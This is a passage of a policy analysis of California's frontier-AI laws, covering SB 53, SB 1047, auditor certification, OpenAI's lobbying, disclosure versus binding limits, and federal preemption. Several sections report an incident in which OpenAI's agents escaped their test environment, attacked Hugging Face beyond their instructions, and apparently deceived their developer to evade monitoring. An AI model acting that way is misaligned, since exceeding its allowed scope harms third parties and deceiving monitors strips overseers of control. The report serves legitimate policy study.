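The certifiers would have been private organisations that audited their own independence from the industry. The Attorney General could have approved their plans but not modified them. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. So the early bill might have entrenched certifiers as well as developers. It didn't have united industry support, though, since the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Consumer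 Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, also opposed it.

The final law is milder. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers do not have to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it.

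Even voluntary audits could become expected. Mondaq advises investors to check whether a company has been audited and to ask questions if it has no audit record. A start-up might then pay for an audit to raise money, although the law does not require one. SB 813 also lets companies reuse earlier audits that meet similar requirements. This avoids repetition, but it saves the most money for companies that could already afford auditors.

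Industry's influence over the standards is harder to judge. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a June version of the bill, in which a seven-member commission would have written the standards. Businesses that develop or use AI would have held two seats, one reserved for a company with fewer than 100 workers. They could not have outvoted the other members, who included the Attorney General or a deputy and representatives of workers and civil society. The law as signed puts the Government Operations Agency in charge, according to the Office of Senator McNerney. The agency will still need technical advice, and the large developers have the most to offer.

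AB 1405 limits conflicts of interest among auditors. An auditor may not examine its own earlier work or accept a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. These rules address bias in individual audits, but they would not stop officials from adopting a standard that suits large companies, which every honest auditor would then apply.

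The pattern of support for the laws also doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture. OpenAI supported both laws, and several AI safety groups supported SB 813. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it thought California was creating its own audit system while national and international standards were still developing. If the laws mainly benefited established companies, more of those companies' trade associations would probably support them.

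### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI campaigned against SB 1047 in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. While legislators were still considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

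OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the American testing centre, CAISI. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would have met California's requirements almost automatically, partly through a voluntary agreement. A competitor without such an agreement would have had to obtain one or follow the state's own rules. The proposal is the clearest sign in OpenAI's record of the company trying to replace a legal duty with official approval it already had.

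But Lehane also asked the governor to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies "are in a better position to bear". This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that OpenAI was trying to drive out start-ups with paperwork. The exemption may have done OpenAI little harm, though, since small developers were not its main competitors.

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

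Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting established companies, because newer ones would have to pay for staff, technology and internal reviews. He added that the protections might still be necessary. His warning depends on the rules eventually covering more companies. If the revenue threshold stays at $500 million, the new costs will fall on OpenAI's large rivals, which can afford them.

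OpenAI could still benefit from a general rule. It was already paying for better security and losing research time, and the rule would make its competitors do the same. That would remove a disadvantage OpenAI had accepted after its own accident, which is different from keeping new companies out. The rule might also help safety, because a developer is more likely to keep an expensive safeguard if its rivals need one too.

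A California rule would not protect OpenAI from every rival either. In his 2025 letter, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their US competitors. If he was right, stricter rules could weaken the largest American developers against Chinese open models, which he said in 2026 were only months behind.

OpenAI may be protecting itself, may have really changed its mind, or may want one set of rules. Its conduct best fits the last motive. In 2025 it wanted California to accept European and federal standards. In 2026 it supported compatible laws in New York and Illinois, even though they were stricter than California's, and described them as steps towards a national standard. It then asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A single standard would save OpenAI money whether strict or lenient, and a lenient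 one that displaced state laws would save it more.

It is also plausible that OpenAI changed its mind, because the Hugging Face attack showed the company that a model can do damage before release. Lehane has said that a national law should include a way to pause AI development, which is a much stronger measure than additional paperwork. But the attack also gave OpenAI an urgent reason to look responsible. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws.

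The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California left SB 53 unchanged. Monitoring them voluntarily while competitors did not would be better evidence that OpenAI believes in the practice than asking for a law. If OpenAI campaigned to lower the revenue threshold, that would suggest more strongly that it wants to entrench itself, because the law would then impose costs on companies too small to absorb them.

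## Do transparency rules delay binding limits?

People who want binding limits on AI argue that transparency and reporting duties can help the leading developers by relieving the pressure on legislators to pass stricter rules. They say that a disclosure law uses up political attention, that companies comply on paper without changing what they do, and that officials keep asking for more evidence and never act.

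California is a good test of the criticism. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with binding limits, in August 2024, but the state instead enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, a year later.

### Political attention

Legislators have limited time, and a disclosure law lets them tell voters that they have dealt with a problem. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people. They thought that it usually fails because people don't read or understand the disclosures, and that it can replace a better but more controversial rule.

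Most of their examples are about consumers, such as borrowers and patients. Readers of AI safety frameworks are more expert, so the objection about understanding is weaker here, but the political objection applies fully.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing organisations notice and respond to those decisions. For example, a diner who sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. Few people can respond so easily to an AI company's safety framework. By this standard, AI disclosure needs readers who can act on it, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing a supplier.

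*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper on training-data laws, warns that enforcing disclosure rules can draw resources away from policing worse practices. It adds that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if disclosing the truth would expose it to larger penalties under copyright or privacy law.

However, a disclosure law delays binding limits only if legislators would otherwise have passed them. The earlier example of a reporting duty can be used to estimate how likely that would have to be for the law to do more harm than good. Suppose a dangerous AI would cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 100. Limits now would still mean a loss of 30 units, while doing nothing would mean an average loss of 200. Reporting first would mean a loss of 85 if officials catch and limit 60% of dangers.

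Suppose also that a disclosure law prevents any early limits. Without the law, the legislature imposes limits with probability q and otherwise does nothing, so the expected loss is 30q + 200(1 − q), or 200 − 170q. This is below the 85 expected with the law only if q is more than about 68%. If officials catch only 33% of dangers, q has to be more than about 37%. So even someone who is sure that strict limits are best should usually accept a disclosure law, unless the limits have a good chance of passing or the law is very weak.

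In California, the governor vetoed binding limits before SB 53 existed, so SB 53 did not displace them. It could still have made legislators less willing to try again.

### Compliance on paper

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that because civil rights law was vague about what counted as compliance, American employers created special offices and written policies to show good faith, whether or not these changed how they treated workers. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges then came to accept such policies as evidence of compliance, so employers helped decide what the law meant.

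SB 53 leaves similar room because it sets no minimum standard for safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating one.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework shows how a company can match the law's wording without giving readers much to check. Zhu found that Anthropic promises in the document to list and justify changes within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as SB 53. The list describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The three earlier versions are no longer on the website that hosts the document, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

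Zhu also considers two explanations for why companies fail to announce changes to their frameworks. The people who write the announcement may not know about every change, in which case they should omit strengthened and weakened commitments at about the same rate. Or the company may want to look stricter than it is, in which case it should omit weakened ones more often. In seven of the eight revisions compared, companies left a larger share of weakened commitments than of strengthened ones unannounced, which fits the second explanation better.

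This evidence is about documents, though, and a company can weaken a written promise but still follow the old one. Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 changed how developers test or protect their models.

### Waiting for more evidence

Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted doubt about the harm and then argued that governments should wait until scientists agreed. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this to a similar passage in a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

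Casper and his colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, five of whom had corporate ties that the article did not list. It asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies and set out four milestones, such as more research on the risks AI adds to existing ones. The critics object that nobody could tell when researchers had reached these milestones.

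SB 53 does not specify any finding that would lead to stricter rules. This is a serious problem for any strategy of learning first, because a government that never says what evidence would be enough can always ask for more. Planners who use signposts and triggers avoid the problem by naming the evidence in advance.

The comparison with tobacco is limited because cigarettes were already killing large numbers of people in 1965, whereas no AI system had caused mass casualties by 2024. But a lack of accidents can create false confidence. Casper and his colleagues point out that nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

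Their paper proposes 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence and criticizes people who want to postpone even those, so it is not an argument against disclosure laws. Its criticism would apply more to what opponents did to SB 53 while the legislature was considering it.

### How the requirements shrank

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. SB 53 never included that limit, but an early version kept weaker forms of several of SB 1047's other requirements.

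In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly independent audits to SB 53, to start in 2030 so that the small auditing industry had time to grow. The legislature then removed them, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's changes | SB 53 as signed | Recommendations of November 2026 |
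|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | Ongoing testing by licensed auditors |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Developer must say whether it has it | Not required | Required |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it caused injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it caused death or injury | Reporting of more kinds of incident |
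| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The legislature also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, a first violation that harmed people or property could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, and a later one 30%. For a $500 million training run, that would have been $50 million and then $150 million.

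*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

These changes support part of the critics' case. California gave up binding limits in exchange for disclosure, then gave up some of the disclosure too. Removing the audits also made it harder to find out whether companies were complying only on paper.

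### The case for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He wanted adaptable rules based on an analysis of how AI was developing.

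SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has most of the same faults. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations and applies regardless of where people use the model. SB 1047 was more adaptable in one respect, because a state agency would have updated its computing threshold every year, while only the legislature can change SB 53's. Newsom could fairly reply that a law covering the wrong models does less damage if it only requires documents. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer wastes some time under SB 53 but might have had to delay the model under SB 1047.

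A better argument for the veto is that nobody had a reliable way to judge whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk". The bill listed considerations for judging a developer's care, such as how good its safety plan was compared with its competitors' plans, but no test that a developer could pass in advance. A cautious company might have held back useful models, while a confident one could have argued afterwards that its risk had seemed reasonable. SB 1047 would also have required audits from January 2026. SB 53's supporters later proposed starting them in 2030 because there were so few auditors.

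Some opponents prefer a national law. After the 2026 attacks, Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. But Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law, so rejecting a state law often meant having none.

After the veto, the working group that Newsom set up consulted more than 60 experts to gather evidence, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, but the group warned in June 2025 that the opportunity to govern AI effectively "may not remain open indefinitely". Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, so his request for evidence did not permanently prevent legislation. However, the legislature removed the audits that the Assembly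 committee had added to follow the group's advice on outside assessment, so the law did less than the state's own experts had recommended.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because there were several ways to trigger the bill. He was running for Congress at the time and had a reason to defend his bill, but his claim is reasonable given the bill's text.

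SB 1047 would have required a developer to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General, even if nobody was hurt, with no exception for tests. One kind of incident was a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack only test targets. Another kind was the critical failure of technical controls, which covers the agents' escape from their test environment.

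But the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". OpenAI could have argued that the agents reached only five datasets, which is far from $500 million in damage, and that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it. The state could have answered that agents loose on the internet and able to break into other companies were themselves an increased risk. The attack was probably reportable under SB 1047, but Wiener's claim is less certain than he made it sound, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it had to report the attack.

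The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have covered the attack more clearly. It covered a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, so the cost of dealing with the break-in might have been enough. OpenAI's agents also apparently deceived their developer to get around monitoring, which the July version covered without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk. A disclosure law could therefore have covered this incident, but the legislature removed much of that coverage when it narrowed the definition.

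Reporting the attack would not have prevented it, and SB 1047's safety requirements might not have either. The bill's limit on using risky models did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but this would have helped little while OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The first yearly audit might have found the weak test environment, but it could have taken place after July 2026. The general duty to take reasonable care might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, though nobody can know.

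A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put California's AI policy about two years ahead. This is plausible, since the state's own experts recommended audits and a shutdown capability about 26 months after the veto. Some of that lead might have been lost, because a badly designed audit system could have needed rebuilding. Early binding laws can also be delayed. Colorado passed one in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect.

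### Stricter rules after disclosure

Illinois added a yearly independent audit to disclosure rules much like California's, which suggests that disclosure alone did not satisfy its legislators. Governor Pritzker signed the law in the month that OpenAI disclosed the attack, so legislators had almost certainly written the audit requirement before they knew about it. However, the audits do not limit what developers may train or release.

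California's report of November 2026 goes much further. According to the Governor, it recommends that the state set mandatory baseline standards for AI companies, instead of letting them write their own, and that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and deployment.

CalMatters reports that the state would license these auditors and could revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or skill. The report also suggests considering whether officials should assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. Under the proposal, auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

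The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 had no such cap. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This disclosure would make a binding limit possible, because the state could hardly enforce one without knowing how much of this work companies were doing.

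J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen also treats transparency rules and binding limits as complementary. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), he argues that voluntary practices cannot replace enforceable standards. His list of federal requirements includes mandatory incident reports alongside tests before release and a government power to intervene.

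### Did SB 53 or the incidents produce this step?

The incidents were the main cause. Newsom's office said the recommendations came after "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. CalMatters described his September order for the report as a response to public alarm and the attacks. The facts that alarmed people came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside investigators and journalists, and SB 53 had not required anyone to report them.

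SB 53 still affected what happened next. An emergency office was already responsible for AI incidents, so legislators could ask it in August why it had received no report, and its answer identified a specific fault in the law. Several of the recommendations correct SB 53, for example by shortening the deadline for reports and protecting contractors who raise concerns. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true, given how little its yearly review covers, but amending a law is usually easier than starting without one.

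Without the incidents, California would probably still have only SB 53 and a voluntary system for auditors. This is the most worrying part of the record for anyone who wants to learn first and limit later, because the warning came from an attack that happened to hurt nobody, rather than from the law that was supposed to provide it. If the first large incident had killed people, the same sequence would have looked like a failure to act in time.

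California has also not yet adopted any of these limits. The November recommendations are not binding, and the legislature could not take up bills based on them until 7 December 2026. Anthropic welcomed parts of the report, but companies often support a principle and then oppose the details. In 2025, a committee hearing added the audit requirement, and amendments removed it about seven weeks later.

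## Do early measures survive a change of government?

Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will inherit SB 53 and the November recommendations for strengthening it. A government that wants to learn before it imposes limits needs its early measures to last until the danger appears, which may be after it has left power. The table compares eight measures by legal form.

| Measure | Legal form | Political change | Result by early December 2026 |
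|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty for AI developers | Executive order | New president, January 2025 | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | Proposed regulation | Same | Commerce never issued a final version |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office inside a federal agency | Same | Trump's officials renamed it and kept it, but it has lost staff |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Part of a ministry | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024 | Labour renamed it and gave it more money |
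| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | State statute | None in Colorado; new president | The state postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | EU regulation | New Parliament and Commission, 2024 | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Same regulation | Same | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | None in California yet; federal opposition to state AI laws | In force since January 2026 |

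### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to question companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to report to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' locations and computing power.

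In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using these powers. Commerce also ran a pilot survey. In September it proposed the rule that Winter and Bullock discuss, which would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions. Probably no model released before 2025 had crossed the threshold, so the reports must have been mostly about plans. The government did not publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether they informed any decisions.

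The companies had asked only for changes to the details, but the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and some Republicans argued that a law about defence production could not justify it. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it.

The burden of reporting probably had little to do with Trump's decision to revoke the order. The order was long and also dealt with civil rights, immigration and jobs, so revoking it removed a light reporting duty along with a lot of policy he opposed on principle. The reporting duty might have had a better chance of surviving in a separate order, although he could have revoked that just as quickly.

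For the next eleven months, no American law required frontier developers to send a government anything comparable, until SB 53 filled part of the gap. But the order's threshold survived in all three state laws and in the main bill in Congress.

### Why the testing institutes survived

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as Biden's order. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups asked Congress to make it permanent. Congress didn't, but Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

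The British institute also went through a change of government but fared better. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour took office in July 2024. In February 2025 Labour changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and dropped bias and free speech from its work, then increased its funding.

Neither institute had a statutory basis, so legal status can't explain why they lasted. They place no duties on companies, and they investigate questions that security officials of any party want answered, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

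However, the American centre, CAISI, has a small budget and has lost staff. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have established it in law, authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Even if the bill had passed, Congress could have declined to appropriate the money.

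### Colorado and the EU

Colorado's 2024 act, a heavier measure, required those who develop or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI and the US Justice Department sued the state. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

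Colorado abandoned its act without a change of government. The same governor signed both the act and the later law that undid it. Because the rule was in a statute, no official could revoke it alone, but the legislature could still reverse it, and did so before anyone had to comply.

The EU's delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also had little to do with a change of leadership. The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed both the Act and the postponement. Companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. The National Law Review reports that those duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, instead of mostly in August 2026. The disclosure duties for general-purpose models started on time and are still in force.

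### The preemption dispute

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could end SB 53 even if California still supported it. The first serious attempt was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If the clause had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

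Trump then tried to do some of this himself through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, he also used the order to ask White House officials to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with his policy.

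EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order directs federal officials, and the next president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and federal funding.

The White House has also discouraged states from passing AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. Connecticut's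 governor signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked for a veto.

#### From a three-year bar to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published their bipartisan draft on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, but only for three years. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that companies would use the provision in court to challenge other state laws.

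The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. A court might read "new" as sparing existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets.

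The three-year limit belongs to the June draft, which people have since confused with the July one. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bar would last even longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it had no end date.

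In exchange, the country would get a federal law stricter than SB 53 in several ways. An official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Companies would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and could owe $1 million for each day of a violation. The sponsors' summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring an injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

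ARI's best objection is that the bar on state rules would take effect at once, while the system of private auditors would take years to build. Incident reporting could have a similar gap, because the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a way of receiving reports (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If the bar covered SB 53, developers might not be legally required to report incidents anywhere for up to six months. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

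#### The floor proposed after the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, an approach called floor preemption.

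This was a large change for Trahan. In July she had promised developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In June she and Obernolte had written that AI policy could only be "built to last" if both parties wrote it (reported in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the new version, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

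A federal floor would protect SB 53 only where SB 53 is stricter, and Congress would have to say how to compare the two laws. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72-hour one, but SB 53 protects whistleblowers, while ARI says the July bill gives them no way to report a violation. If courts compared whole laws, California might lose its whistleblower protection because its deadline is longer. Comparing one provision at a time would avoid this, but companies would then have to combine rules from several jurisdictions.

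That is why the industry dislikes a floor. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that companies need a harmonised national approach and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of disclosure rules for a few frontier developers. Butler wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard, which would leave states less reason to add their own.

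By 2 December Congress had not passed any of these proposals. If Trump vetoed a floor, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. The states may move first. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011.

### What makes a reform last?

The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He found that a reform is more likely to last if it changes the politics around it, by creating organised groups that benefit or by leading companies to invest on the assumption that it will stay. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes around competition, which made the reform very difficult to reverse. The tax reform of 1986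 closed many loopholes, but Congress gradually opened new ones because the groups that wanted them stayed organised, while taxpayers in general had little reason to organise in the reform's defence.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied federal programmes created since 1971 and found that Congress was more likely to end a programme when its own party make-up had moved away from that of the Congress that created the programme. This gives some support to Obernolte and Trahan's argument for writing AI policy together.

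The AI cases fit this research only partly. An executive order was the easiest measure to remove, but Colorado's act and the EU's original timetable were changed despite being law, and both institutes survived without a statute. Statutes do seem to slow removal, since Colorado took two years to replace its act, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office.

Whether a measure survives is better explained by whether organised groups benefit from it. Companies and security agencies had uses for the institutes, but Biden's reporting duty had hardly any defenders outside government because the reports were secret and few people would notice if they stopped. Transparency duties give outside groups more reason to defend them. The Midas Project needed published documents to make its complaint against OpenAI, so it would have a reason to fight for SB 53.

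Companies that have spent money adapting to a policy have a reason to defend it, but this protects light rules less. Airlines had rebuilt their whole business around deregulation, whereas an AI developer that has written a safety framework would lose very little if California repealed the duty to have one. Companies did not yet have to comply with Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk duties, so those that had prepared least had the most to gain from delay.

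Light rules may also last because they bother nobody. *Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) examines how policies provoke a backlash, especially when organised groups face losses. Testing institutes and disclosure duties impose few losses. If that is why they survive, their survival is not evidence that they work. Biden's reporting duty is an exception, since it burdened companies very little but was still revoked by a president who objected to the order it was part of.

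Eight measures are far too few to separate these explanations. The heavier duties were also the ones that had not yet started, so either their burden or their timing could explain what happened to them. SB 53 has so far cost companies little, and California has not had a new governor since it became law. It will be a better test if California adopts the November recommendations, because companies would then have much more reason to want it repealed.

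Voters may also matter more than they did when Trump revoked Biden's order. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills and local construction, and would not necessarily defend a reporting duty.

### Should an early measure be easy to repeal?

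Collingridge advised people to choose what they could undo, but that also makes it easy for a later government to undo a measure for bad reasons. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with only a signature, and he could have done the same even if the reports had contained a serious warning.

The earlier example of a reporting duty shows when easy repeal is worth this risk. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that officials catch 60% of dangers, and that any repeal comes before the measure has cost or saved anything. Compared with doing nothing, reporting saves 47 units if AI is dangerous and wastes 3 if it is harmless. Weighted by the chance of each case, the expected saving is 9.4 units and the expected waste is 2.4. Easy repeal is therefore useful only if a government is at least about four times as likely to drop the duty when AI is harmless as when it is dangerous. A new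 president who cancels his predecessor's policies on principle does not meet this condition, because he is equally likely to drop the duty in either case.

Binding limits imposed now, by contrast, would save 70 if AI is dangerous and waste 30 if it is harmless. Multiplied by the same probabilities, these become 14 and 24. Because the expected waste is larger than the expected saving, easy repeal helps even if the decision to repeal has nothing to do with the danger. But if dangerous AI would cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the expected saving rises to 194. Easy repeal would then help only if a government were more than about eight times as likely to drop an unnecessary limit as a necessary one.

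Legislators should make reporting duties fairly hard to repeal and binding limits easier to repeal, unless the possible harm is very large. They can put the reporting duty in a statute and let an agency adjust the details, so that legislators don't have to reopen the whole law to correct a threshold. A short law on a single subject also gives opponents fewer reasons to attack it than Biden's order did.

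Early measures are also more likely to survive when several states have overlapping laws. If California, New York and Illinois each had a 20% chance of repealing their law, and their decisions were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. A federal law like the July version of the FRONTIER Act could displace all three at once, and repealing it would then leave no such law in place until the states acted again. Floor preemption, where federal law sets only a minimum standard, would keep at least the stricter state rules as a backup, but companies would have more paperwork.

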